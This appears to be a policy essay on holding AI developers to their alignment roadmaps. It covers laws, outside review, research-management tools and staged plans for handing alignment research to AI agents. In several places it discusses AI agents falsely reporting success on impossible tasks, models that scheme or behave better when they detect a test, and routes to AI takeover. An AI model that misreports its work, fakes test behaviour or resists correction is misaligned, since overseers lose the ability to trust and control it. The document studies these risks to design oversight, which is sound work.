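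### Who can hold a developer to its plan

GovAI objects that Anthropic sets the roadmap's non-binding goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". GovAI suggests that Anthropic could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for each goal. Several groups could put pressure on a developer that grades itself too kindly, but each lacks some of the information or power it would need.

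Employees know the most, since all of Anthropic's full-time staff can read the unredacted roadmap. They can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously, and the company must investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also must not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. However, missing a goal that isn't a commitment doesn't breach the policy. An employee would have a stronger complaint if Anthropic had hidden the miss, because its risk reports must cover every change to the roadmap and every failure to meet a goal. A later risk report therefore has to cover the retirement of the alignment goal, and readers can then check whether the explanation has become any more specific.

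Anthropic also hires an outside organisation about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a roadmap exists and that the company reported on it, but the review doesn't cover whether its goals were any good.

The board has more power, but Anthropic's rules don't require it to use that power on the roadmap. The board must approve any change to the scaling policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy doesn't say who must approve changes to the roadmap. Anthropic could therefore drop its only alignment goal without the approval it needs for even a minor edit to the policy. The trust already writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual self-assessment whose first topic is whether the technical problems of AI safety are solved. It could comment on the roadmap's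 grades in the same way.

Investors have recently become more important to enforcement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important to its value, so executives have a new reason to be accurate about safety goals. But shareholders may profit if the company releases a model sooner, so they are more likely to punish a false statement than an unambitious goal.

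Large customers, such as banks or government departments, could ask for more than accuracy. Their contracts could require the supplier to give notice before weakening a safety goal, and let the customer leave without penalty if the supplier weakens it. This would work best for customers that could switch to another supplier. It would do little about models that a developer uses only for its own research, because no customer buys them.

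### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to give published safety frameworks legal weight. Its strictest rules apply to developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

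New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, and record how and why they change it. They don't always have to publish the framework, and when they do, a summary is enough.

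All three cover the danger that people lose control of a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California’s SB 53* lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks the law covers. So a developer has to describe how it currently manages that danger, but none of the three requires it to state what its alignment research should achieve, or by when. A developer could comply by writing every year that it tests its models for sabotage and monitors their use, even if its methods never improved.

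A developer that put research milestones in its California framework would be legally bound to follow them, which gives it a good reason to put them elsewhere. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, and keeps its scaling policy and roadmap apart from it. When it published the compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Anthropic did explain in its log why it abandoned its alignment goal, but if the goal was never part of the legal framework, the company could have dropped it without giving any reason.

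*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about this arrangement. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the scaling policy that has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He has a point, because a company that risks a fine for every missed research target will set very easy targets. But automated alignment research relies on internal models, so the lack of binding provisions on them is the most important gap here.

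Making a safety framework binding achieves little if its commitments are weak, as they are in the published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

Legislators could avoid this by penalising false reports instead of missed targets. A law could require each large developer to publish dated alignment goals and grade them against the original wording. It could fine developers for claiming a success they hadn't had or for deleting a goal without notice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the American state bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. If that pattern holds, such a law is more likely once several developers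 have published roadmaps voluntarily, which is a good reason for Anthropic to set an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles, which include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement, but not the publication of research goals.

Consumer law may already cover some dishonest grading. American law forbids deceptive business practices, which broadly means misleading reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If Anthropic missed a goal it had called ambitious and subject to change, that would probably not be deceptive. Falsely announcing that it had checked its training data might be, especially because Anthropic intends the roadmap partly for customers. A regulator would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is harder for an obscure research goal than for a promise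 about privacy.

Courts, unlike readers of a change log, can order a company to hand over internal documents. If a developer wrote publicly that a goal was badly designed but privately that it couldn't meet the goal, a lawsuit might reveal this. But lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, and they take years, while alignment plans need a check that works within weeks.

### Sample rules for change

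The rules below are invented for a developer that already has an outside reviewer with a fixed appointment, as in the terms of reference for a progress review.

- *Grading.* Within 30 days of a deadline, the developer grades every part of the goal as met, partly met or missed, using the wording in force 60 days before the deadline. The reviewer publishes its own grades next to the developer's.
- *Notice.* The developer announces a change at least 30 days before it takes effect, at the top of the plan and by email to anyone who has signed up.
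- *Reasons.* The announcement states what the developer has learned since it set the goal, what it will do with the people and computing power it frees, and whether it could have met the goal as written.
- *Old text.* Every version stays online, with the changed words marked and a plain summary of their effect.
- *Outside sign-off.* The reviewer must approve any change that weakens a goal, including a later date, a lower score or a narrower test. The reviewer also decides whether a change counts as weakening.
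- *Replacement.* The developer can't retire the last goal in an area without setting a new one. If it needs time to think, the old goal stays in force for up to 90 days. After that, AI systems take on no new kinds of alignment task until there is a replacement.

The notice rule has to require more than posting a marked-up document. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about its ASL-4 safeguards, the level above its current protections. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up file linked from its version history, but the history page didn't highlight the change. Few people open such files, so a change explained only there gets little scrutiny.

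Under these rules, Anthropic could probably still have postponed its security project, because a reviewer would have seen a plausible reason and a new date, but it would have had to ask more than ten days before the deadline. The new wording on the constitution would have counted as weakening, and the reviewer might have approved it on condition that the company publish major revisions sooner. Anthropic could have stopped checking its training data once it had used planted examples to show that the check added nothing. It could not have retired the whole alignment goal in October without replacing it.

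The developer will object that an outside reviewer could force it to waste months on a useless target. An emergency clause would help by letting the developer stop work on a goal immediately, as long as it asks for the reviewer's approval within two weeks. If the reviewer refuses, the developer may still drop the goal, but it has to record the goal as missed and publish the refusal.

Strict rules for weakening a goal might also tempt developers to set easy goals from the start. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's earlier safety levels were valuable because they forced the company either to do what it had promised or to admit that it hadn't. An easy goal would never force that choice. When a developer first sets a goal, the reviewer should therefore publish an estimate of how likely the developer is to meet it with no extra effort. If the estimate is 95 percent, the developer should get little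 credit for meeting the goal.

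## Templates from research programme management

Strict rules for grading a goal don't help much if the goal was badly chosen, or if nobody decided in advance what would happen after a failure. Government agencies have dealt with both problems for decades because they fund research that may fail. Four of their tools, and a fifth from scientific journals, could make an alignment plan easier to check.

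To compare them, imagine a project to stop AI research agents from claiming success they haven't achieved, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did on impossible coding tasks. The researchers plan to train agents on both possible and impossible tasks and reward them for correctly reporting which ones they completed.

### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier directed DARPA, the American military's agency for high-risk research, from 1975 to 1977. He wrote eight questions for researchers to answer about a proposed project, and as DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* explains, the agency still applies them to every proposed programme. For the honest-reporting project, the answers might be:

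1. *What is the aim, in plain words?* Our agents should stop saying that an experiment worked when it didn't.
2. *What do people do now, and where does it fall short?* People and AI monitors read the agents' logs, but they can't read all of them carefully.
3. *What is new, and why might it succeed?* We reward agents for admitting failure. Training that rewards only success may teach them to fake it.
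4. *Who benefits?* Anyone who relies on research done by AI systems.
5. *What could go wrong?* Agents might learn to recognise our impossible tasks and keep lying elsewhere, or give up on hard tasks that they could have finished.
6. *What will it cost?* Four researchers and 300,000 hours on our current chips.
7. *How long will it take?* Nine months.
8. *What are the mid-term and final exams?* After three months, a small model makes false claims on fewer than 10 percent of new impossible tasks. After nine, our newest model does so on fewer than 2 percent of tasks set by an outside evaluator, and still completes as many possible tasks as before.

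OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team answered several of these questions, but it set no mid-term exam to check progress. When OpenAI disbanded the team, outsiders couldn't tell whether its research had been on course.

There is little evidence that Heilmeier's questions lead to better research. DARPA notes that innovative organisations around the world use them, but this shows only that they are popular. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* collects the views of experts from DARPA-style agencies, but expert opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects would be. Still, the questions take very little time to answer, so a developer risks almost nothing by publishing its answers.

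### Technology readiness levels

In 1974 a NASA researcher devised a seven-level scale for rating how ready a technology was for use. The current version has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have reported a basic principle. At level 4, components work in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has succeeded on real missions.

The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, explains how to assign readiness levels. An independent team reads the test reports, interviews the testers, and checks how the test conditions differed from real use. If the team and the project's manager can't agree on a level, the report presents both views and the evidence for each.

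The guide includes four cases from an earlier GAO study:

| Product | Level of its key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four products are too few to prove much, though the pattern is striking. Cruise control for a car is also easier to develop than a new military helicopter, and GAO acknowledges that the Comanche suffered from changes to its scope and funding as well as from immature technology.

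The scale below is an invented version for the honest-reporting method. "Small" means a model that a university could train, and a false claim means saying that an impossible task is finished.

| Level | State of the method | Evidence that moves it to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea | Researchers explain why rewarding honest reports should carry over to new tasks, and cite the results they rely on. |
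| 2 | A defined method | They specify the training data, the measure of success, and a result that would make them give up. |
| 3 | Works on one small model | Over five training runs, it at least halves false claims on tasks the model hasn't seen. |
| 4 | Works on several small models | It does the same for three families of model, on long research tasks as well as short coding ones. A test able to detect a two-point loss of general ability finds none. |
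| 5 | Works on a large model | Another team gets at least two-thirds of the improvement on a model that took a tenth as much computing power as the developer's best. |
| 6 | Works on a copy of the frontier model | The improvement survives the rest of the developer's normal training. The method also works on copies that an outside evaluator has secretly trained to lie. |
| 7 | On trial in a real frontier training run | The developer trains one version with the method and one without. For three months, people recheck a random sample of both versions' reports on real work. |
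| 8 | A standard part of frontier training | Outside experts spend a month looking for situations in which the model still lies, and the developer publishes what they find. |
| 9 | Relied on | The method has held up through two generations of models in daily use. A safety case may now depend on it. |

By a similar standard, the deception repair that Anthropic's agents found in August 2026 would be at level 3, because Anthropic's check for lost abilities was too small for level 4. The earlier weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 failed at level 5.

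Two of GAO's rules are especially useful here. First, a group of technologies gets the level of its lowest-rated member. A safety case that needs three methods, at levels 8, 7 and 3, is therefore rated 3, even though the average is 6. Second, a proven technology needs a new assessment when people use it in a new environment. A new generation of models is a new environment, so the honest-reporting method should drop back to level 5 until it passes the level 6 tests again. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for only one to six months.

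GAO also warns that managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. An AI company has a similar temptation to accept an immature alignment method when its next model can't go ahead without it.

### Stage gates

A readiness rating matters only if a decision depends on it. In the 1990s, the Department of Defense and NASA used these ratings at stage gates, where officials decide whether a project may enter its next and usually more expensive phase. American law now bars a major weapons programme from entering full development until the responsible official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.

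One recent gate ended in a "go" decision. In 2018 the Navy hired two companies to demonstrate technology for a pod that jams enemy radar. An independent Navy team examined both prototypes the next July and confirmed that the technology was available. The Navy then proposed building the pod on a fast schedule.

The Army's Future Combat Systems, a network of 14 weapon systems, went ahead without that assurance. Halfway through its development schedule, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme ended in 2011. GAO attributes this partly to poor oversight, but also to technical problems, cost and the Army's buying strategy. A strict gate might therefore not have saved the programme, though it would probably have reduced the amount spent before it failed.

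For the honest-reporting project, the natural place for a gate is between levels 4 and 5, because experiments on large models cost so much more:

- *Go* if an outside evaluator confirms the evidence for level 4. The team receives 200,000 chip-hours.
- *Hold* for up to six weeks if the method works on some families of model but not others. The team may use small models to find out why.
- *Stop* if false claims have fallen by less than a quarter, or if agents have simply started to give up on hard tasks. The chips go to the next alignment project on a published list.

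Someone who doesn't manage the project makes the decision and publishes the reasons.

GAO recommends three options when a technology isn't ready: use a more mature alternative, change what the system has to do, or keep working. Changing what the system has to do is easy to overlook in alignment. For example, if nobody can make agents report honestly, the developer can limit them to work that a program can check.

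### Payment by milestone

When NASA needed a replacement for the Space Shuttle's cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, it paid companies for results instead of covering their costs. According to NASA's history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), NASA and each company agreed on a series of milestones, each with a fixed payment and objective criteria. NASA paid only after confirming that the company had met a milestone, and the company covered any cost overrun. The original agreements offered SpaceX up to $278 million for 22 milestones and Orbital Sciences up to $170 million for 19.

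A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, had signed an agreement worth $207 million. It passed three milestones but couldn't raise the $500 million in private money it needed. NASA extended the deadline, then ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid $32 million, about 15 percent of the total. Four months later, NASA signed Orbital instead.

Both remaining companies reached the station late. SpaceX arrived in May 2012, nearly three years behind schedule, and Orbital in September 2013, more than two years behind, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013). But the original schedules allowed less than three years for work that NASA officials said normally takes five or six. Each company took a little under six years, so the programme was about as fast as usual.

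The savings were larger. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* quotes a NASA estimate that the agency would have spent $1.7 billion to $4 billion developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in-house. SpaceX spent about $390 million, including work on an earlier rocket. A revised estimate, reported in Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*, put the cost at $443 million under the commercial approach and $1.4 billion under NASA's usual one. NASA couldn't determine how much of the difference came from the form of the agreement and how much from other things about SpaceX.

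Boeing's Starliner is evidence against expecting similar savings everywhere. The Space Review reports that Boeing lost $2 billion on its fixed-price contract to carry astronauts, and that thruster failures on the first crewed flight forced the crew to return on a SpaceX craft. A fixed price is risky when nobody knows how hard the work will be, as is usually the case in alignment research.

A funder could still use milestone payments for the honest-reporting method. In this invented version, it offers each of two competing teams up to $4 million:

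| Milestone | Payment |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator approves 500 test tasks, half of them impossible | $300,000 |
| The method reaches level 4 | $700,000 |
| The method reaches level 5 | $1 million |
| The method reaches level 6 on a developer's frontier model, and the team publishes the results | $2 million |

Half of the money depends on the last test because that test matters most. NASA did this less well in its later contracts for regular deliveries. Its inspector general found that Orbital was on track to receive, before its demonstration flight, up to 70 percent of the money for six missions. NASA replied that waiting to build the rockets would have been riskier.

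Before they start, the teams also need a developer to promise to test a successful method. Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure on the lack of a similar promise, because investors wouldn't pay for a spacecraft that NASA hadn't committed to using.

### Registered reports

Milestone payments give a team a financial reason to make its results look good. In scientific publishing, registered reports remove one reason to do this. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

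*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Journals' preference for positive results probably explains part of this gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, which would widen the gap without any bias.

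Registered reports also seem to be good papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared them with ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

Researchers can't always carry out an approved plan. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a project that set out to repeat 193 important cancer experiments from 53 papers. The journal *eLife* reviewed every plan in advance, but the project managed to repeat 50 experiments from 23 papers.

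Machine-learning researchers have tried the format too, in workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that early feedback is particularly valuable when experiments use a lot of expensive computing power. But *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that registered reports require qualified reviewers, who are hard to find. Researchers can preregister a study without reviewers by having a third party timestamp the plan.

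The honest-reporting team could use a registered report for part of the level 6 test. Anthropic left a similar question open by not testing whether its agents' repairs survived extensive further training.

- *Question:* Does the method still work after further training on ordinary coding tasks?
- *Method:* The team trains ten copies of a model, five of them with the method. All ten then receive the same further training and attempt 400 new impossible tasks.
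- *Prediction:* The five treated copies make at most half as many false claims as the others.
- *If the prediction fails:* The journal publishes the failure, and the method stays at level 5.

Journals couldn't review every experiment as a registered report, because AI agents may run hundreds in a few days. A developer should use registered reports for the few experiments that a safety decision depends on, and have agents preregister the rest.

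### How alignment differs from building spacecraft

NASA knew what it wanted from SpaceX, it could refuse to pay, and everyone could see whether the cargo arrived. Alignment research may have none of these advantages.

A frontier developer mostly pays for its own alignment research, so no customer can withhold the money. NASA's partners, which covered more than half of the development costs themselves, were motivated by the prospect of delivery contracts as well as by NASA's payments. The first round of contracts was worth $3.5 billion, and the NASA Office of Inspector General reports that a second round in 2016 was worth up to $14 billion. An AI developer wants to train and sell its next model, so a regulator, board or large customer that can delay this can insist on a readiness level first. If the developer's own managers make every decision, they will probably open the gates whenever the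 company is in a hurry.

The lack of a known target is harder to fix. NASA had hundreds of requirements for a spacecraft approaching the station, and nobody can write such a list for an aligned model. The list doesn't have to be final, since NASA changed its technical requirements more than 70 times during the programme without paying extra, but somebody has to be able to start it. The tools do suit a method for one well-defined problem, such as false claims of success, because people can agree on what counts as one. But a developer could have ten such methods at level 9 and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had described.

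The test of success is the weakest part of the comparison because, unlike a rocket, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. GAO accepts technology readiness level 6 for some space technology because engineers can't easily test it in space. Alignment researchers likewise can't give a powerful model a real chance to seize control. But space engineers understand how a vacuum chamber differs from space, while alignment researchers often don't know which details would reveal a test to a model. Developers should therefore never treat a method for preventing a takeover as proven by tests alone, and should keep other protections that work even if the method fails.

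### Whether gates discourage ambitious research

A team that must pass a gate every few months has a reason to choose projects that are likely to succeed. An idea that would transform the field but has a 10 percent chance of working will usually fail, and its researchers may lose their funding. This is a serious objection to using gates in alignment research, where small improvements to existing methods may not be enough.

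A gate can instead depend on how much the team will learn. Suppose researchers think a method has a 50 percent chance of working on large models, and they can choose between two tests.

| | Demanding test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the method works | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of passing if it doesn't | 20% | 85% |
| Overall chance of passing | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that the method works, after a pass | 82% | 53% |
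| Chance that the method works, after a failure | 11% | 25% |

The 82 percent comes from dividing the chance that the method works and passes by the overall chance of a pass:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

A team that loses its funding if it fails a test will choose an easy one, which it will probably pass and learn almost nothing from. If funding at the gate depends instead on how much the team learns, it should choose a demanding test, because either result would change what it does next.

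Teams can abuse this rule too, since almost any failed project has taught somebody something. To prevent this, the researchers should write down their estimates beforehand, along with the decision that each result would lead to. If both results lead to "continue", the experiment shouldn't count towards passing the gate. The developer should still require a method to succeed before relying on it. For example, a well-designed experiment showing that agents lie is a good reason to fund more research, but not to trust the agents.

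### Existing uses in AI safety funding

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used phases in Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited proposals for a machine-learning team to work throughout 2026 and 2027. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the budget as £18 million. Applications closed on 1 October 2025.

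Less than two months later, ARIA cancelled the programme's work on specialised AI systems and put more effort into mathematical tools that any AI system could use. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so specialised systems were no longer the best investment. By May 2026, ARIA had also narrowed the programme's applications to cybersecurity.

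This looks like a sensible "stop" decision, made before the two years of work were due to begin. It followed from a change in the answer to Heilmeier's second question, about what people can already do, rather than from a failed test. At its gates, a developer should therefore check whether newer models have made a project unnecessary, as well as whether it is succeeding.

The revised programme is harder to assess. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* introduces each area of work with a question, such as what systems and behaviours researchers can model formally. Such questions describe a research area well, but an outsider also needs a test to tell whether the work has succeeded.

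The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project and lists Anthropic among the funders. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI added about £5.6 million, bringing the total to over £27 million, and that the fund was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

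A fund like this could pay by milestone or require registered reports, because it can withhold money from the researchers it supports, but it has no such power over the AI companies, which are its donors. It could also use a second round of grants as a gate, funding larger experiments only for methods that had worked on small models. Capacity reported in February that a second round was due later in the year. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A team whose method reaches level 4 may therefore have to find another funder, and a developer willing to lend it a large model, before attempting level 5.

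## What a plan would state at each level of AI capability

A readiness scale tracks one alignment method at a time. A developer also has to plan for AI systems taking over more of the research, because checks that suit a coding assistant would be far too weak for agents that decide how to train their own successors.

A plan could divide future AI capability into four levels. Each level needs a test that an outsider could run, since otherwise people could argue for months about whether a developer had reached it. The tests below are invented.

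- *Assistant.* People do the research, and AI helps with individual steps such as writing code. A developer stays at this level until its agents pass the next test.
- *Assigned tasks.* An outside evaluator gives the agents 50 alignment tasks with written instructions and a clear score. Each would take a skilled researcher between four hours and three days. The agents complete at least half without help.
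- *Whole projects.* The evaluator gives the agents 20 one-paragraph problems that would each take a small team about three months. The agents choose the questions, the experiments and the measures of success. Outside experts compare the results with human teams' work, without knowing which is which, and rate at least half of the agents' projects as highly.
- *Handoff.* AI systems direct the research. This test is about who decides, because a handoff can happen without anyone announcing it. For three months, people have changed or rejected fewer than one in 50 of the agents' decisions about what to study, what to train and whether a model is safe enough.

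A low rejection rate might only mean that the agents made good decisions. The evaluator could test this by inserting some deliberately bad ones. If managers approve those too, they are no longer directing the research.

As of late 2026, AI is at the assigned-tasks level, at least for work that a program can score. Anthropic's agents repaired known alignment failures in runs of up to 48 hours. It's less clear that AI has reached this level on everyday research, since OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of their two-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The whole-projects level still looks some way off. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and OpenAI wrote in September that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

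### Two earlier plans in stages

Sam Bowman (2024), who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a checklist in three chapters. In the first, preparation, AI can't yet replace people in every remote job. In the second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI is starting to be able to, and people can still loosely follow how it works. By the third, AI is far more capable than people, and Bowman expects little safety research to be left for them. He wanted Anthropic to keep a few detailed draft safety cases and to favour research that would fill the gaps in them. He also proposed a "LeCun Test" for scaling policies, named after an AI researcher who dismisses many worries about AI. A policy passes if a company that put such a sceptic in charge of carrying it out would still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. This is a good test for an alignment plan too. The checklist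 wouldn't pass it, because Bowman expected the second chapter to begin "gradually and somewhat ambiguously" and stressed that nothing in the checklist was a firm commitment by Anthropic.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Josh Clymer, 2025) sets out a plan for an imagined responsible developer called Magma. The plan changes once AI agents speed up the software side of AI research threefold, a threshold Clymer calls "fairly arbitrary". Before then, Magma makes its models more capable as fast as it can and spends most of its safety budget on preparing for later. He reasons that eight months of research at ten times the usual pace, with AI help, would be worth more than six years at the usual pace. After the threshold, Magma aims for one of three outcomes: a long pause agreed with competitors, which Clymer prefers; AI systems that make its human researchers obsolete; or letting competitors overtake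 it while it puts its resources into safety. It should leave AI development to AI agents only if people have as much reason to trust them as to trust human developers and the bodies that keep those developers in check. The agents must also be at least as capable as people in every way that matters for safety, including wisdom. Clymer writes that his plan is "not meant to be enforceable". This is a serious weakness, because a company could use the plan to justify racing now and then never agree that the time to slow down had come.

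### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a more detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The delay depends on controlling AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

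The scenario comes with an alignment roadmap for a worse situation, called Plan C, in which a company has to manage without such an agreement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a co-author call the roadmap a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is in the lead and that its competitors would overtake it within one to twelve months. They also assume that its leaders would make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but would still lean towards going ahead. They admit that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan. They recommend it as the best use of limited time, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

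The roadmap has four phases:

1. *Preparation* has already begun. AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly, and they don't yet transform safety research.
2. *Mitigation and elicitation* starts when AI speeds up AI research labour more than threefold, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. Scheming becomes a serious danger, but AI also becomes very useful for safety research, and the company has to work out how to get good research from it.
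3. *Pause* starts, by default, when AI systems are capable enough for a handoff, whether or not they are aligned enough. The company stops increasing its models' general capabilities. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and better at safety research.
4. *After the handoff*, AI systems manage the development of their successors, and people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy.

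Safety research would probably speed up less than capability research, because its results are harder to check. One of the roadmap's estimates uses the formula

safety speed-up = (capability speed-up)^0.6.

When AI speeds up capability labour 3 times, safety labour speeds up 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times. When AI speeds up capability labour 15 times, safety labour speeds up only 15^0.6 ≈ 5.1 times. The exponent is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a company could truthfully announce that its safety researchers were working five times as fast while they fell further behind its capability researchers.

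The company's most important decision is when to pause. Pausing later gives it more capable AI help and more powerful models to study, but the risk of takeover grows as models improve. Greenblatt and his co-author seem to think this risk stays fairly low until AI is capable enough for a handoff. The company should pause sooner if it can't manage even weaker models safely, or if its lead is long enough for it to stop twice. It might also slow down early if its competitors advance mainly by stealing its work, because then they would slow down too. It should continue past the default point only in special cases, such as when people can check more research than the AI systems can produce.

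The company also has to decide how long to pause. Signs of scheming are a reason to pause longer, and a competitor catching up is a reason to pause for less time. The company shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because the AI systems that take over the alignment research will need time to align their successors.

If the company catches a model scheming, it should reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, and keep records that sceptical outsiders can verify. It could then use the evidence to press for an international agreement. Under the roadmap, the company should also be cautious about training the behaviour away, because the model might learn only to avoid getting caught.

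If a handoff looks too dangerous, the company could stop, let competitors overtake it, and give them its safety research. Or it could use AI to develop emulations of human brains, which could work at the speed of AI systems. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort.

Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that companies will make these decisions deliberately. They expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly and hand off too late, by default, as people become too slow to follow what is happening.

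The roadmap shows clearly which decisions a company will face and what evidence should change them, but its thresholds are much harder for an outsider to use. One author gives an 80 percent chance that AI research labour will be between 5 and 100 times faster when AI becomes capable enough for a handoff, and that range is far too wide for a trigger. Even the start of the second phase is open to dispute. Clymer guesses that a threefold speed-up in software research would make AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times faster. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about 2, so Anthropic may have entered the second phase during 2026, though another company could easily read the same numbers differently.

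### The conditions for a handoff

Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe what a handoff would require in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Their conditions come down to five:

- The agents aren't scheming.
- They match top human experts at work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual alignment research and strategy, and they apply themselves to it as people would.
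- They continue to accept correction from an agreed group of people or an institution that people run.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of decades of human work, as they learn more and influence each other.
- They have enough of a lead over less careful developers to do the job.

Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which agents that start out good enough, though not perfect, make each generation of successors more aligned and wiser than the last. They are fairly confident that something like this exists, but not that it is easy to reach. They put the chance of success given a good start above 90 percent, even with a lead of only about a month, though no experiment supports that number.

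Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off work to agents only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker agents are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and they might still run more than 30 times faster than people. They also expect developers to hand over some tasks completely, long before the rest. For instance, people could keep making strategic decisions until they had agents they could trust to make them.

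To gather evidence, a developer would first have to rule out scheming, because a schemer could fake its results on every other test. It could then test agents on hard problems whose answers people can check afterwards. The AI 2040 roadmap suggests having agents try to rediscover unpublished safety research, or design a rocket without testing it, which people could then build to see whether it flies. These are good tests of reasoning without feedback, but an agent could design an excellent rocket and still be bad at judging whether its successor is honest.

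Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing off decisions, when AI systems make the choices, from handing off trust, when people could no longer recover if the AI systems turned out to be misaligned. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, people hand off trust around September 2027. For at least several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians still argue about what to do and give orders, which the AI systems obey.

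Counting rejected decisions wouldn't detect a handoff of trust, so a developer could add an unannounced drill in which the reviewer has people switch off all the research agents for a day. If they can't, the developer has already handed off trust. Success would be only weak reassurance, because a scheming model might cooperate until it was sure of winning.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of the goals in its safety roadmap by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, perhaps as soon as early 2027. The goals include long-range security projects, automated investigation of attacks, a published policy roadmap, systematic alignment audits, and central records of its AI development, which AI would search for problems.

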